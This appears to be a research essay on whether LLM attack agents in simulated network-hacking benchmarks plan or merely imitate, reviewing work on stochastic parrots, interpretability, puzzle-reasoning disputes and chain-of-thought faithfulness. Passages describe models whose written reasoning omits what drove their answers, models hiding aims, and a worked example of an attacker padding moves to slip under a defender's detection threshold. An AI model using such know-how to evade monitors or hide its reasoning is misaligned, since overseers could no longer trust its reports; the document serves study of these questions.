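To settle the dispute for security, researchers would have to run a model hundreds of times on long attacks before RL, then test whether it can complete any of the attacks it had always failed after RL. None of the security studies here reports such a test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a long attack on Zero Energy, but that result is compatible with both views because there are no scores for the same models before RL.

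## Do these agents reason or imitate?

GPT-4 can't have won in NetSecGame by repeating a memorised list of moves, the simplest kind of imitation, because the addresses and the target data changed in every game. But it could have won either by planning its attacks or by fitting new details into a familiar routine. Distinguishing between these would require changing the rules or the kind of goal, which the experiment never did.

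The phrase "stochastic parrots" appears only in the paper's title, and Rigaki and colleagues don't cite the work that introduced it. Readers can take the title as mocking the phrase or as accepting that it fits these agents, so it doesn't help answer whether they reason or imitate.

### The octopus and the parrot

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrots". Bender and Koller call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page, sounds and bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and represent it as pairs of an expression and a communicative intent, the purpose for which a speaker uses the expression. Understanding an expression means working out the intent. A system that learns only by predicting text never sees the intents,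 however many expressions it sees, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen the islands. Once it can predict B's replies well, it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk without trouble. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus replies with the praise B usually gave to similar messages, and A may well accept it because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

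Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping wouldn't solve the problem. People keep finding new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would need infinitely many stored replies.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) define a stochastic parrot in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper largely about the social risks of large language models. They describe a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, guided by how likely the pieces are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They also deny that its text rests on a communicative intent, a model of the reader's mind or a model of the world. Lacking a model of the world would matter most for an attacker, because planning requires some model of what each move will change.

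Experiments also supported both papers. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that single words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to chance. In another test, BERT did worse than chance on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. These results show that a model can score well by using shortcuts, but BERT is much weaker than GPT-4.

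### Does the argument apply to a hacking agent?

One of Bender and Koller's examples is close to hacking. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't execute a program if it had never seen one run, because code alone doesn't show what the instructions do. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner equipped to recognise and interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning.

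Writing about hacking contains many records of this kind. A CTF walk-through that shows a command and its output gives evidence of what the command does, roughly as a unit test does for a program. It is debatable whether a model can use such records if it wasn't designed to look for them, but a model that learns from them has more evidence of meaning than the octopus.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on people's judgements of its answers. These judgements, which the octopus never had, carry some information about what the people wanted. In the simulator, GPT-4 makes a move and the next prompt shows what changed. Bender and Koller count computer file systems among the abstract worlds that language can be about, so a simulated network should qualify too. But this contact with the network comes after training and does not change the model's weights.

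One philosophical reply is that a speaker can refer to a thing without direct contact with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would say nothing. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

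A language model's training text has the same history, so its words might refer to things the way Luke's do. Mandelkern and Linzen don't consider this argument decisive, because it depends on whether a language model counts as part of the community.

Even if the reply succeeds, it does little to show whether these agents plan. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that an n-gram model, which picks each word using only the few words before it, can also produce meaningful words, since it copies them from people who meant something. No one would expect such a model to plan an attack. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the related worry that reference looks "too thin" if it is just a historical link between a word and an object. An address in GPT-4's output may well refer to a simulated machine, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4 chose to attack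 it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, offers a more useful answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that we learn little about how a model predicts text from knowing that this is its task. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, tracking the state of the world, and finding a principle that connects many facts.

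Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. They then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote and was not merely correlated with the bridge.

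Beckmann and Queloz use "grokking" as their example for principles. In grokking, a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to solve new ones. The model usually becomes simpler internally at that point, as if a compact rule had replaced the stored examples.

These findings count against the claim that language models can only stitch text together, but they don't show which method a model uses on a particular task. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model contains sophisticated mechanisms alongside memorised fragments and crude shortcuts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the field "deeply divided" on whether models understand language.

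The experiment closest to attack planning used the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves from written game records, without showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered position.

Researchers could try the same with an attack agent by finding the model's representation of which machines the attacker controls, changing one machine in it from "not controlled" to "controlled", and checking whether the model then searches that machine for data. gpt-oss-120b would be a better candidate than GPT-4 because its weights are open. NetSecGame's prompts would first have to stop listing the controlled machines at every move, so that the model had to keep track of them from its past moves.

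### What behaviour can test

"Reason or imitate" runs together three questions about an attacker:

- Does it understand, in the sense that its words mean something to it?
- Does it plan, by predicting what its moves would change and choosing those that lead to the goal?
- Does it only replay sequences that were common in its training data?

Winning games can't prove that the attacker understands what it is doing. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and gives perfect answers in Chinese. If Searle is right that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, the attacker could likewise play well without understanding the game. Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough test, so they would treat some failures as evidence that it doesn't understand.

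Planning and replay are easier to test because they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes. A strict replayer repeats an exact list of moves, while a loose one follows a routine such as "scan a known network, then find services on a known host" and fills in the specific network and host from the current state. The table shows what each kind of attacker should do if researchers changed NetSecGame and the prompt explained the change without giving an order of steps.

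| Change | Exact replay | Routine with blanks | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New addresses | Fails | Wins | Wins |
| Nonsense names for the five actions | Fails | Does much worse | Wins, perhaps more slowly |
| New goal: discover a certain service | Wastes moves on stealing data | Wastes moves on stealing data | Skips exploits it doesn't need |
| Control of a machine lapses after three moves | Keeps the old order | Keeps the old order | Searches each machine as soon as it takes it |
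| Legal moves sometimes fail without notice | Moves on | Moves on | Retries a move that changed nothing |

Two of these tests would need little new software, because NetSecGame already has settings for the goal and the probability that a move succeeds. When a move fails, the attacker's only sign of it is an unchanged state.

Researchers have tested language models with nonsense names outside security. Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, and a disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but fewer than 5% of the disguised ones, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% and 53%. These drops in accuracy suggest that both models relied on familiar wording. But o1-preview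 couldn't have solved half of the disguised problems just by repeating memorized solutions, so it must have worked from the stated rules at least some of the time.

GPT-4 did much worse on a planning problem when the problem was stated without its usual terms. The NetSecGame simulator uses ordinary security terms for its actions, so GPT-4's results there are harder to interpret as evidence of planning.

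### Evidence that fits both readings

The best evidence that these agents plan is that GPT-4 won even when the addresses and goals were random. But the goals differed only in which data to steal and where it was, so a fixed routine for stealing data could also win.

LLM-BERT, from the 2026 test by Lukáš and colleagues, shows that a choice of moves learned by imitation can still work when addresses change. Its small models learned to choose moves by copying ReAct's, and it won about as often on unseen addresses as on familiar ones. LLM-BERT isn't a pure imitator, though, because a larger model still wrote its analysis of each state.

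The usual evidence for imitation has similar problems. GPT-4 followed a standard attack order, but the prompt included that order along with the rules, so GPT-4 may have been following instructions rather than replaying its training data. A planner would also have chosen much the same order, since an attacker can't search a machine before controlling it. A more informative test would keep the rules in the prompt but remove the order.

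Some models, mainly those weaker than GPT-4, invented machines or data. Inventing a plausible address is weak evidence of text prediction without a model of the network, because a person attacking a real network might also guess at a neighbouring address. Happe compares small numbers of hallucinations to human testers trying out hypotheses. That comparison fits a guessed address but not an attempt to copy data that nobody has found, which is better evidence that the model had lost track of the situation.

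Loops of repeated actions are probably the strongest evidence that these agents don't plan. A planner should recognize that scanning the same network twice gains nothing, especially when the prompt forbids it. GPT-3.5-turbo repeated actions even when its past actions were in its context.

The 2026 ReAct agent is a less clear case. Its prompt held only its last ten actions, so in a typical game it could repeat an early move with no record of it. The lists of known machines and services should still have shown that some moves were pointless. But most of its losses came from invalid replies, which may not reflect its planning at all.

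GPT-4's failure to adapt to the defender is hardly evidence about whether it reasons or imitates, because its prompt never mentioned a defender. Even a perfect planner would have failed in the same way with that prompt.

A fairer test would describe the defender's rules in the prompt and look for moves that make sense only as a way around them. Under the values documented for the later version, a search for services is risky if such searches make up at least 30% of the last five moves. An attacker that spends three moves on each server in turn sometimes makes two searches in five moves, or 40%. Adding two harmless moves before each search would lower the share to 20%. Each pair of extra moves would lose two points but avoid a 7.5% risk of losing about 140 (the 50-point penalty plus most of the reward for winning), which is an average loss of about ten points. If an attacker deliberately wasted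 moves in this way without crossing another threshold, its behavior would be hard to explain as replay of a standard attack.

GPT-4 no longer stopped early in the CyberBattleSim chain once the prompt exaggerated the size of the network. This result is ambiguous too. A planner would search further if told that the network was larger, but so would a model that had simply learned to continue a task when the text implies that it isn't finished.

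Lukáš and colleagues used a method that could help with such cases. For each step t, they work out what share of the games still running use each type of action:

P(a at step t) = games that use action a at step t ÷ games still running at step t

If 200 games are still running at step 5 and 150 of them use an exploit, exploits have a 75% share at that step. Profiles of these shares were compared on familiar and unseen addresses to find where an agent's behaviour changed. Comparing profiles before and after a change of goal would show whether an agent drops the steps it no longer needs.

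### Do human testers work from patterns too?

If penetration testing is largely pattern-matching, as Happe argues, it should suit language models, which are good at matching patterns. Similarities between targets also help. Over 90% of the world's thousand largest companies use Microsoft's Active Directory to manage users' access, so a weakness found at one company often turns up at another. Web applications vary more, but those built with the same tools tend to have similar flaws.

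The patterns go beyond single weaknesses. Testers who find an outdated security setting may suspect that the whole network follows ten-year-old practices and choose their attacks accordingly. Language models can also switch between kinds of work, for example by testing a website they find during an attack on a company network.

Happe adds that pattern-matching handles uncertainty well. A failed attack may lock an account or crash a server, making some of the attacker's information outdated. A traditional program needs explicit rules for discarding old information, whereas a language model can give it less weight as the text in its prompt changes. This is plausible, but the loops in NetSecGame show that models don't always take account of even a simple record of their own moves.

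The paper presents this account as speculation. The account rests on a few studies of how testers work and on one author's 13 years in the profession. It covers only practitioners who look for known kinds of weakness, not researchers who discover new kinds.

If Happe is right about practitioners, relying on known patterns doesn't distinguish language models from skilled people. The people who played NetSecGame also picked up patterns between games, and they needed about as many moves as GPT-4. Calling the people's play "planning" and GPT-4's "parroting" would require evidence from outside the game.

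People can notice when a pattern doesn't fit and work out why, which is impossible by replay alone. A tester who suspects old habits throughout a network has a hypothesis that the next result can refute. A useful test of a language model would therefore include a network that looks like a familiar type but breaks the pattern partway through.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Happe mentions "contested research" suggesting that reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, improve on earlier models only at pattern-matching. The best-known dispute is over *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never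 put a larger disc on a smaller one.

The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. They also wrote less working as they approached that point, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 to solve. The Tower of Hanoi is far more common in textbooks and on the web, so this last result fits imitation well.

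Alex Lawsen replied within days that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the larger puzzles needed more text than the models could output. Some of the river crossings had no solution, but models were still marked as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a program that generated the moves instead of the moves themselves, models did well on a large Tower of Hanoi. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it sounds, because writing such a program is a standard programming exercise.

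A model's accuracy can also collapse on long puzzles even if it uses the right method throughout. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs, and practically no chance of completing the 32,767 for fifteen.

A replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in July 2025 partly supported each side. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes 255 moves, even when the researchers split the task into smaller steps. Output limits therefore explain some of the original failures but not all of them.

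The dispute suggests that long attacks may not show whether a security agent can plan. An agent may fail a long attack because it has a small chance of error at each step, or succeed by repeating a familiar step many times, as in the CyberBattleSim chain. A short attack with an unfamiliar rule would test planning better than a longer chain.

### Why the written reasoning doesn't settle it

In NetSecGame, an agent's written reasoning gives little evidence of whether it planned, because the ReAct analysis only lists the available options. The analysis need not include a prediction of what a move would lead to, even if the model made one.

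GPT-4 also did nearly as well without the inventory. With a single prompt and no written analysis, it won almost every undefended game in the small scenario, though it took about five more moves on average. Most of the processing behind its choices must therefore have happened without being written down.

More detailed reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. An agent that recalled the solution to a CTF challenge from its training data could likewise write a convincing derivation without mentioning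 that it had done so.

Explanations that a model gives after the fact are no more reliable. In other 2025 work, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model approximated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

Written reasoning probably reflects a model's actual reasoning more reliably when a task is too hard to do without it. Models in the Anthropic study could easily use the hints without writing about them, but a model that needs several intermediate results has to put some of them in the text. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025 and found that models struggled to hide their aims when the task forced them to reason in writing. A long attack on a real network resembles such a task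 more than a single move in NetSecGame does.

An agent can also reason well and act badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) examines whether coherence, grounding and competence go together in AI systems, and an attack agent can easily have one without the others. It might write a sensible analysis of a network and then name a machine that doesn't exist, or choose the right machine but write the command in a format that the simulator can't read.

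Researchers can test whether an agent's written analysis affects its moves by editing the analysis. In NetSecGame, they could delete the best option from it, or add a false statement that the attacker controls a certain machine, and leave the state unchanged. If the next move stays the same, the analysis had little effect on it. If the model acts on the false statement although the state contradicts it, the analysis does affect the move, but the model isn't checking it against the state. A planner should detect the contradiction and act on the state.
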